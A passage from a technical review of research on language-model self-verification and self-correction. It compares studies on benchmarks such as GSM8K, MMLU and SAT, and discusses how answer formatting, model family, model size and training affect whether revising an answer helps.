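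Reasoned checks improve slowly as models grow. In Song and colleagues' GSM8K results, the relative gap for the reasoned score rises by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, based on the smallest and largest models in each of the six base families. This range is rough because four of the families have only two or three sizes. At that rate, doubling a model from 7B to 14B would add about 2 to 4 points to the relative gap. If the model is right 80% of the time, that is less than one extra right answer per hundred.

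The more dependable benefit of size is that larger models reject fewer of their own correct answers. The clinic's nurse would have fewer good answers to review, but just as many bad ones might still pass the check.

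## Checks that revise answers

An unattended program has no one to review rejected answers, so it often asks the model to revise them. Whether this helps depends on how often revision corrects wrong answers (the repair rate) and how often it makes correct answers wrong (the damage rate). Both rates are hard to measure, partly because software has to extract an answer from the model's text before scoring it.

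### Finding an error and fixing it

A typical loop calls the model three times. In the first call, the model answers the question. In the second, it sees the question and its answer and writes a critique. In the third, it writes a final answer that takes the critique into account. Some systems combine the last two calls, and others repeat the loop until the answer stops changing.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the three-call version for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, two rounds lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 62.0% to 36.5% and that of GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each lost less than two points. Earlier studies had reported gains from similar loops, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the models never revised a right answer. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

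To correct a wrong answer without an answer key, a model has to detect the error, locate the faulty step and replace it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately in the hosted models GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's chat model. Each model attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then re-examined the ones it got wrong.

Claude 3 Haiku got 148 problems wrong. When Li asked for a verdict on those solutions, it recognised only 15 as wrong. When Li asked it to check each step and correct any errors, it reached the right answer on 43. At least 28 of those corrections were to solutions it approved in the verdict test, so it was probably solving the problems again rather than finding its mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. Li tested only wrong solutions, so we don't know how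 many correct ones the models would have rejected or made wrong.

Li had each model generate hints about where its own errors were, but the hints were often no use. With them, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that the hints hurt every model, although DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

A hint may do little good if it points to a step after the first mistake. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) uses a mathematical model of reasoning to show that revising failed attempts can greatly outperform independent sampling if the language model reliably finds the earliest wrong step, but that the advantage disappears if it finds only later ones.

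### Gains from readable answers

Benchmark software scores a response as wrong if it can't find a final answer in the expected form, for example because the model ran out of tokens or copied a placeholder from the instructions. A revision gives the model a second chance to write its answer in the right form, so measured accuracy can rise even if the answer stays the same.

Chen and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 29 model-task pairings, including four repeats with a different review prompt. They used Qwen3.5 at 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B and Gemma 4 at 12B, all with thinking off. After the model answered, they told it to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer. Each answer went through up to two reviews.

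They then split the result into three parts:

change in accuracy = net gain from changed answers + newly readable right answers − right answers that became unreadable

The first part covers only questions where the software could read both answers. It is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of all questions. If the software could read neither answer, the question counts as wrong both times, so it doesn't change the total.

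Qwen3.5 9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. That is 58 more correct answers out of 400 questions. The published rates imply that 79 of the first answers were unreadable, and that 55 of these became readable and correct after the review. The other three, or 0.8 points, came from changed answers.

This split does not show whether the review also improved some of the 79 unreadable answers, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test. They kept the text of the original and revised responses, added a request for a single letter at the end of each, and allowed only the option letters as output. With every answer readable, the gain fell to 5.3 points, or 21 questions.

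Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between 0.8 and 5.3 points and don't choose between them. The review may have produced better answers to some questions whose first answers were unreadable, which the 0.8 figure can't include. Or the request for a letter, which is a small new attempt at the question, may have changed some answers. A third possibility is that some first responses ran out of tokens mid-reasoning and the review let the model finish. That would be a real improvement, but a higher token limit might have achieved it without a review.

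The model could recover most of the unreadable answers without a review. When Chen and colleagues continued the first responses with "Therefore, my final answer is", the model answered 52 of the 79 questions correctly, almost as many as the 55 it got right after the full review.

The 9B result on MMLU is the largest apparent gain among the 29 pairings, but the pattern is common. In the six pairings where at least 8% of the first answers were unreadable, forcing a readable answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain from changed answers. (Chen and colleagues count eight such pairings, but only six in their table meet the 8% condition.)

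Unreadable answers can also make revision look harmful. An earlier set of prompts often left too few tokens for the revised response, and Qwen3.5 4B appeared to lose 6.8 points on GSM8K after revising. Unreadable answers accounted for 6.5 of those points. With better prompts and more tokens, the same model gained 1.0 point.

The answer format can also lower scores. Chen and colleagues tested a published prompt with instructions to keep the answer if confident and otherwise update it. Qwen3.5 9B fell from 89.5% to 85.5% on GSM8K, where the original study had reported a gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt requires the answer to be placed between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen models also use for headings, and the software misread the output as a result.

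### The end of harm at 4B

Among readable answers, the smallest models behave quite differently from the rest. The table shows the share of these answers that each model changed, followed by the net effect of those changes on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 4.5% / +1.0 | 19.9% / −2.3 | 17.2% / −4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 15.5% / −2.3 | 7.4% / −2.3 | 7.5% / −5.3 |
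| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.3% / −0.3 | 0.0% / 0.0 | 0.3% / +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.8% / +0.3 | 3.1% / +0.8 | 0.8% / −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.0% / 0.0 | 0.0% / 0.0 | not tested |

The 0.8B and 2B models changed many answers and lost accuracy in five of six cases. Models of 4B and above changed hardly any answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the odds of changing a right answer to a wrong one were about 21 times as high in the two smallest Qwen models as in the 4B and 9B models.

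That estimate rests on four models. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in three. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a difference between these particular models, not as a general law. They tested the Qwen models only at 4 bits.

This boundary differs from the size at which revision starts to help. On MMLU, changed answers in the Qwen3.5 family contributed −2.3 points at 0.8B and 2B, nothing at 4B and +0.8 at 9B. The apparent gain rose from 2.0 points at 0.8B to 8.0 at 2B, 10.5 at 4B and 14.5 at 9B, which overstates how much self-correction improves with size.

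The apparent gain rises with model size mostly because larger models can answer more of the questions. After the review, 30% of the 0.8B model's unreadable answers became correct, compared with 70% of the 9B model's. Such a curve mainly measures how well each model answers questions, and self-correction contributes only slightly.

By the break-even formula, the two smallest models have damage rates too high for their repair rates. In the larger models, both rates are close to zero. Revision no longer does harm because these models rarely revise, so the user waits longer for the same answer. A 4B model is therefore safer than a 2B model in a revision loop, but there is little reason to use the loop with either.

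Much larger models showed no benefit either. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on Tencent's Hy3 and NVIDIA's 550B Nemotron 3 Ultra and found apparent gains of 8.0 to 27.5 points, but the net contribution from changed answers was zero in all five tests. This part of the study is weaker because 22% to 49% of the first answers were unreadable and Chen and colleagues lost access to Hy3 before they finished.

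TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers, is the main exception. The 4B model changed 11.4% of its answers and gained 3.0 points, while the 9B model changed 19.2% and gained 0.8. Some of these gains could come from rewording, since an answer has to match an accepted form to count as right. Chen and colleagues also tried revising only the 9B model's least confident TriviaQA answers. On held-out questions, this scored only half a point higher than always revising or never revising, whichever did better.

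### The same question in 29 open models

Other model families don't show the same boundary. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared the accuracy of 29 open-weight models before and after revision on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which a model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

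Qwen2.5 has the most evenly spaced range of sizes in the study. The table shows its change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 model | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −8.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 14B | −6.0 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| 32B | −0.7 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| 72B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

In the BoolQ column, as in Chen and colleagues' result, the harm fades with size and no clear benefit appears, but here the harm is still large at 14B. Llama 3.1 shows no such trend, losing 1.0 point at 8B and 1.1 at 70B. Mistral's 123B Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so a score far below 50% suggests a formatting problem or that the model reversed most of its answers.

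Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B all start at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, as they would if each gave the same reply to every question. The zero for Qwen2.5 7B on this benchmark therefore probably doesn't reflect good judgement.

Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K also looks doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, although human graders in Srivastava and colleagues' study judged 81 of 100 answers from the same model correct. The first answers in Zhang's test were evidently far below what the model can do, so revision may have made up for a poor setup more than for poor reasoning. Even so, revision made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

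The rule for choosing the final answer also affects measured accuracy, so a study that reports results under only one rule could make a model look either stable or useless. In one of Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5 32B had to reply with an instruction to keep or change its answer. Accuracy was 37.1% when the software followed those instructions and kept the first answer if the reply was unusable. It was 0% when the software scored whatever new answer it could find in the reply.

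Zhang also compared five review prompts on 11 models, applying each to the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

### Larger gains on checkable tasks

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report much better results. They tested five models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions and word games. Revision improved the models' average score on every benchmark.

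The gains were largest on SAT problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

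Ease of checking also seems to matter within the reasoning benchmark. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy its 23 sub-tasks are to verify, and the ratings correlated with the average gain (rank correlation 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations, where a model has little to check its choice against.

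It isn't clear how much of this comes from unreadable answers becoming readable. Stav and colleagues left out empty responses but don't report how many of the others contained a readable answer. An SAT answer has to list every variable in a set format, so a response can leave some out. The low number of spoiled answers doesn't settle the question, because making an unreadable answer readable also counts as a repair and spoils nothing.

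The prompts may also have helped. With the first SAT prompt, the model has to analyse the formula, while with the revision prompt it has to check each clause one by one. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in an older study of a writing task. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts gave no new information about the task, but such prompts can still help by giving the model a better way to check its answer.

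The SAT results are still the best evidence here that revision can help when the model has a definite procedure for checking. They may not apply to a 4B or 9B model, since none of the five models is a small open-weight one. Song and colleagues' Sudoku results add to this doubt, because Qwen-2 72B gained from checking finished grids and the 7B version didn't.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

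Li reports an "accuracy-correction paradox" in which weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors. If this held for small models, they would be better candidates for revising their own answers than large ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
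| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

The intervals overlap widely. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the paradox depends on a handful of problems.

Li proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips that rechecking can catch. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that checkers miss more of the errors that strong models make, but the evidence for it is weak. The models classified their own errors, and the shares given for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from 30 errors. They match four, three and two errors out of nine.

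Models that make more errors have more room to improve. If revision had not turned any right answers wrong, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 45 corrections would have added 9 points over the 500 problems, compared with 1 point for DeepSeek. The smallest Qwen3.5 models also had plenty of errors to correct, but they mostly lost accuracy because they changed too many right answers to wrong ones.

### When more thinking doesn't help

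Chen and colleagues turned thinking off, so their results don't cover models that reconsider while they reason. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, studied this kind of reflection in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B and in Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B. They used problems from competition mathematics and GPQA. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts.

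The researchers looked for places where a model wrote a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "check". From each one they generated eight continuations that kept the word and eight in which they blocked all such words. They used the difference in success between the two sets to measure how much the reflection helped. Small models used these words often, but larger models benefited more from them.

Reflection helped mainly when the model could already reach the answer some of the time. If at least one of eight continuations from a given point succeeds, Lee and colleagues call the obstacle an execution bottleneck, because the model can solve the problem but doesn't do so reliably. If none succeeds, they call it a knowledge bottleneck.

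At knowledge bottlenecks, adding a prompt such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped only modestly. A relevant hint that didn't reveal the answer helped much more, while a hint meant for another problem helped little. Smaller models, which are more likely to lack the knowledge they need, also used the relevant hints less effectively.

The two situations are hard to tell apart because a rare success may not appear in eight attempts. Of 76 points with no success in eight continuations, 28 had at least one success in 64. Prompts to reflect still brought only limited gains at those 28 points, while hints helped substantially, so the practical conclusion holds even though the model sometimes contained the needed knowledge.

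Lee and colleagues then trained 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 to get help from a stronger model. The small model works on the problem first and can send short questions about a missing fact or formula. The stronger model receives only these questions and is instructed not to solve anything. Training began with 475 examples and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and penalised expensive help.

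The table shows the results on 1,158 problems that the original 4B model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | At least one right in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, told how to ask but not trained | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to ask | 16.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to ask | 22.2% | 51.8% |
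| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 41.6% |

The trained 4B model beats Qwen3 14B if one right answer in eight attempts is enough. Using that advantage requires recognising the right attempt, which small models don't do well. On a single attempt, the 14B model is clearly ahead of the trained 4B model and about level with the trained 8B model.

The trained 4B model did learn something about its own limits. On a sample of 50 problems, asking a question where the model chose to ask one raised its chance of success by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while making it think longer at the same places barely helped. This is useful self-assessment, but it isn't self-validation because the help comes from outside. Asking for outside help also brings back the privacy problem for the clinic, since a question about a missing medical fact could contain details about the patient.

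## Accounting for model family and training

The ability to check answers can differ more between two models of about the same size than between a small and a large model from one family. A reported minimum size may therefore depend largely on which models the researchers tested. The models compared below are all dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same.

### Checkers of similar size

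Phalod tested five models from 1.1B to 8B on multiple-choice questions. After choosing an option, each model had to label it "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" relative to "False" served as the model's confidence. The study evaluated confidence by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

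The first table covers ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. LL-AVG and LL-SUM are the two scores computed directly from the options' probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | LL-AVG | Self-check | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
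| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |

The self-check raises AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 for Qwen2.5 7B and lowers it from 0.511 to 0.463 for DeepSeek's slightly larger model. Self-check AUROC differs by 0.42 between the two models, while going from 1.5B to 7B within Qwen2.5 adds only 0.12. DeepSeek's small drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.100 to 0.002, but its self-check is still no better than guessing.

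DeepSeek's model learned to reason at length before it answers, but this test allowed no reasoning before either the answer or the verdict, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training harms self-checking. The model's accuracy of 27.8% is also close to guessing on questions that mostly have four options. The model is a version of Llama, and Phalod didn't test the ordinary Llama 8B, so the result can't separate the effect of DeepSeek's training from the effect of the underlying model family.

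The TruthfulQA results, on questions that invite common misconceptions, are less favourable to self-checking.

| Model | Accuracy | LL-AVG | Self-check | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

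Qwen2.5 7B is the only model here whose self-check clearly beats LL-AVG, and it still falls well short of LL-SUM. TinyLlama's self-check is so misleading that reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.637, better than either probability score. Qwen2.5 1.5B's result depends on the prompt's wording. Changing only the opening sentence, to describe the task as an audit, raised its AUROC from 0.548, clearly below LL-AVG, to 0.620, slightly above it.

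In both tables, self-check quality follows accuracy much more closely than size. On TruthfulQA, ranking the five models by self-check quality gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and on ARC-Challenge the only exception is a near tie between Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but part of what looks like a difference between families may be that some models can't answer these questions without reasoning, and so can't judge the answers without it either.

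LL-SUM also does better on ARC-Challenge than expected from its AUROC. For Phi-2, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, is 0.233 with LL-SUM and 0.275 with the self-check. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rates are 0.273 and 0.298. The self-check has the lower error rate for Qwen2.5 7B (0.143 against 0.154), but this is a small gain for a second call to the model. It also has the lower rate for TinyLlama (0.700 against 0.714), but most of that model's accepted answers are wrong with either score.

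### Lenient and strict families

AUROC doesn't measure how many wrong answers a model would approve if it had to give a verdict. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* by having four models judge each of their own GSM8K solutions eight times. In the table, verifier gain and coverage are calculated from the published accuracies and error rates for a system that acts on a single verdict.

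| Model | Accuracy before | False acceptance | False rejection | Verifier gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 36.4% | 17.7% | 14.1 points | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 72.5% | 4.8% | 2.7 points | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% | 70.7% | 11.1% | 5.7 points | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 35.8% | 60.9% | 1.4 points | 38% |

Llama 3 8B is the clearest example of a model that solves problems well but checks its answers poorly. It solved 80% of the problems, but it accepted 39% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. Mistral 7B solved far fewer problems and approved most of its answers. If a clinic had a nurse review only the answers the model rejected, Llama would send the nurse mostly correct answers, and Mistral would let most errors through without review.

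Within Qwen2.5, the larger model rejected fewer right answers but accepted twice as large a share of its wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across larger models generally. The 72.5% figure is imprecise because it probably rests on only about 25 wrong answers. It is consistent with Phalod's good AUROC for the same model, since a model can rank its answers well and still accept them too readily. A stricter cutoff on its confidence would help in that case.

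The task matters as well. When Qwen2.5 7B judged its own tool calls, it accepted 87.5% of the wrong ones and 94.3% of the right ones, so its verdicts were nearly as uninformative as Llama's on GSM8K.

Wu and colleagues also report damage rates of 79% to 94% for these four models, but those rates are weak evidence of how the models ordinarily revise. The researchers deliberately altered the problem statement that the model saw when it revised, for example by changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes". The model saw the original statement when it gave its verdicts, so the verdicts are a fairer basis for comparing families.

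Without the alteration, Qwen2.5 3B corrected 42.3% of its wrong answers and made 2.0% of its right ones wrong, and five rounds of revision raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. This is unusually good for a 3B model, but Srivastava and colleagues measured 84.7% for the same model on a first attempt, so much of the gain may only make up for weak first answers.

The difference between families affects software built around these checks. Wu and colleagues designed a method that estimates a model's error rates, mostly from its repeated verdicts, and stops revising when another round would probably do harm. In the test with altered problems, Qwen2.5 3B scored 72.2% with this method and 70.0% without revision. Llama 3 8B fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. Its verdicts on right and wrong answers were so similar that the method misestimated the model's error rates and kept revising. A more cautious method,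 which replaced an answer only if the new one got at least five more approvals out of eight, kept Llama at 79.3%.

### Checking habits in two 3B models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at where such differences might come from. They gave the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

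The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to count four behaviors in the models' reasoning, including checking a result and abandoning a failed approach. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It even showed them more often than the 70B version of Llama 3.1, which rarely abandoned a failing approach. Here the difference between families outweighed a more than twentyfold difference in size.

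To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on worked Countdown puzzles that showed those habits. After the same reinforcement learning as Qwen, Llama matched or exceeded it. Examples with wrong final answers were just as effective if they showed the habits. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so length can't explain the gain.

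Models can also learn these habits from more general text. Further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical writing, selected and reformatted to contain checking and backtracking, brought Llama to about Qwen's level after reinforcement learning. Training on similar writing that contained few of these habits did not have this effect.

This is good evidence that Llama's weak result at 3B was due to its earlier training rather than a shortage of parameters. It is weaker evidence about self-validation, because the study measures how often a model checks its work, not how often those checks are correct. Countdown answers are also easy to confirm with arithmetic, and frequent checking may be less useful on tasks where errors are harder to see.

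### Training a model to revise

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tried to teach two models that are now old, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, to revise their answers. They split the job between a verifier, which decides whether an answer needs revision, and a refiner, which criticises and rewrites it.

The models generated the training examples for the refiner. A model solved each question ten times, then saw one of its wrong solutions next to a right one and explained the mistake. The researchers kept an explanation only if the model could use it to reach the right answer. They then trained the model to write the criticism and the correction without seeing the right solution. The verifier was a separate copy of the model, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong.

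Training made the refiner much better at correcting wrong answers. When the answer key was used to choose which GSM8K answers to revise, the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 4.0% to 14.0% for Llama 2 13B and from 2.1% to 17.4% for Gemma 7B. These rates are still low, given that the answer key is a perfect verifier.

The models lost most of this improvement when they relied on the trained verifier. About 63% of Llama's first answers to GSM8K were wrong, but its verifier sent only 19% of its answers for revision. Based on the published rates, revision could have added at most 2.1 points to accuracy with this verifier, compared with 8.8 points with the answer key. More training examples for the refiner raised accuracy when GPT-4 or the answer key chose the answers to revise, but not when the small verifier did.

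Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models need strong verifiers, and their results support this for these two models. The study doesn't establish a 13B limit because it includes no larger model trained in the same way. Its verifiers also learned only from right-or-wrong labels and gave verdicts without first writing out any reasoning.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used a more direct training signal. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B and rewarded them only for judging their own solutions correctly. At each step, the model solved mathematics problems, software marked the solutions against the answer key, and the model then predicted the mark. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't get a high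 reward by approving everything. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with the usual reward for solving problems.

The table shows how often each model gave the correct verdict on solutions written by a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
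| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the 1.5B model to solve problems did not improve its verdicts, but training it to verify raised its score by 16.7 points, above that of the untrained 3B model. The larger models gained about 5 to 6 points. If 1.5B parameters were too few for learning to verify, we would expect the smallest model to gain the least, not the most.

These numbers are limited as evidence about self-validation because the models were judging another model's solutions and the table doesn't separate false acceptance from false rejection. If 62% of the DeepSeek solutions were right, for example, a check that approved everything would do about as well as the trained 1.5B model. The balanced training data make it less likely that the model approves nearly everything, but only the two error rates could rule that out. The training curves do show that the 1.5B model also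 got much better at judging its own solutions.

In a second test, closer to practical use, Chen, Wang and colleagues had the 1.5B model produce several solutions to each problem and compared a plain majority vote with a vote that also used the model's own verdicts on the solutions. After verification training, the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. They made no difference on a third benchmark. On the 2025 AIME, they raised accuracy from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Before training, the verdicts had changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on three of these benchmarks and lowered it by 3.6 points on the fourth.

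The trained 1.5B model's verdicts were useful, but they added little to voting. They also take extra tokens, which could have been used to generate more attempts for a plain vote.

The larger benefit of training a small model only to verify may be shorter answers of similar quality, even without a separate check. Models trained this way solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, averaging 21.7% against 20.2% at 1.5B and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7B. At 7B they used about a quarter as many tokens.

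### Self-verification with a few million parameters

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The largest has about a thousandth of the parameters of a 14B model. These transformers use no natural language. They solve multiplication problems or Sudoku puzzles in steps, mark each step as right or wrong, and try again if they mark it wrong.

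The study also proves that if the network keeps proposing a step until the check accepts one, accuracy rises exactly when the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. The same undemanding condition makes verifier gain positive, but here the benefit builds up over many steps. For instance, if each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step solution is entirely right 35% of the time. A weak check that accepts 90% of right steps and 60% of wrong ones raises these rates to 93% per step and 49% for the whole solution.

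The proof assumes unlimited attempts and the same chance of success on each one. The experiments show how much these assumptions matter. The table gives accuracy on multiplying numbers of up to six to eight digits, where the check marks each step only as right or wrong.

| Parameters | No verification training | Trained to verify, checks off | Trained to verify, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
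| 4 million | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 16 million | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% |

Learning to verify greatly improved the two smaller networks even with the checks turned off, much as it did for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Using the checks then helped the two larger networks and harmed the smallest. The smallest network rejected 37.6% of right steps and accepted 3.8% of wrong ones, which easily meets the condition in the proof, but its accuracy still fell by 8.1 points. A likely reason is that the steps it wrongly rejected were often difficult for it, so another attempt was less likely to be right. Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter in that case.

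The minimum size for self-validation also depends on the type of check. From this table alone, one might put it at 4 million parameters, but with a more detailed check, which marked each part of a step separately, the smallest network gained 2.6 points on the same problems, although its accuracy was still only 4.8%.

These networks learned a narrow skill. The largest one rejected 13.9% of correct steps on the numbers it had trained on, but 86.4% on numbers of nine or ten digits, where it solved 1.3% of the problems.

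### What reinforcement learning does to the check

Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. Accuracy usually rose on the kinds of problems the networks had trained on. With its checks on, the 4-million-parameter network's accuracy on the multiplication problems in the table rose from 62.2% to 77.0%.

The check became much more lenient. Its false rejection rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. The benefit of turning the checks on shrank from 5.3 points to 3.4. False acceptances rose in 20 of the 25 cases in which false rejections fell by more than 5 points. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other and did not produce a better verifier.

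They argue that rejecting a correct step wastes some of the limited steps allowed during training, so the network earns more reward by approving too much than by rejecting too much. They tested this by setting the error rates artificially, with false acceptances fixed at 10%. The network learned to check 59.8% of its steps when the check rejected 10% of correct steps, but stopped checking entirely when the check rejected 40%.

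Something similar may happen in ordinary language models. Lu and colleagues found that further training by the developers raised the false acceptance rate of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the 3B model for solving problems lowered its share of correct verdicts. A model trained to reason may therefore check its work often, as Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models do, but not strictly.

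### Evidence that size limits training

Two studies suggest that small models benefit less from training than large ones. In one, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 reasoning traces substantially improved only the 32B version of Qwen2.5. The smaller versions got better at predicting the text of similar traces but didn't solve more problems.

A 32B model also has more parameters to adjust, which might explain its advantage. The study tested this with a training method that adjusts only 0.03% as many parameters, and the 32B model still improved substantially, so the extra parameters can't be the whole explanation.

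*Through the Valley* (2025) reports that training on more examples can reduce accuracy. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell to about a quarter of its original level after training on 8,000 long reasoning traces, and its responses became much longer. Larger models also lost accuracy. The study suggests that a model first picks up superficial features of the traces, such as their length, and learns to use the reasoning only later.

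With more traces, all the models recovered, and the larger ones recovered faster and more fully. This is the study's most useful result in practice because it suggests that small models can learn from traces but need more of them than large models do.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the successful small models learned easier tasks. Yu and colleagues' networks each learned a single task with fixed rules, and Gandhi and colleagues' 3B models played one number game. Chen, Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of problems, but only in mathematics. The 29 traces, in contrast, were meant to bring out general reasoning. Breadth also seems to matter especially for checking, since Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found that their verifiers transferred to new datasets less well than their refiners did.

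The amount of training also differed. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 training steps with 128 examples each, or up to 128,000 solutions to judge, which is more than 4,000 times the other study's 29. A 1.5B model may need far more examples because it has to acquire abilities that a larger model already has.

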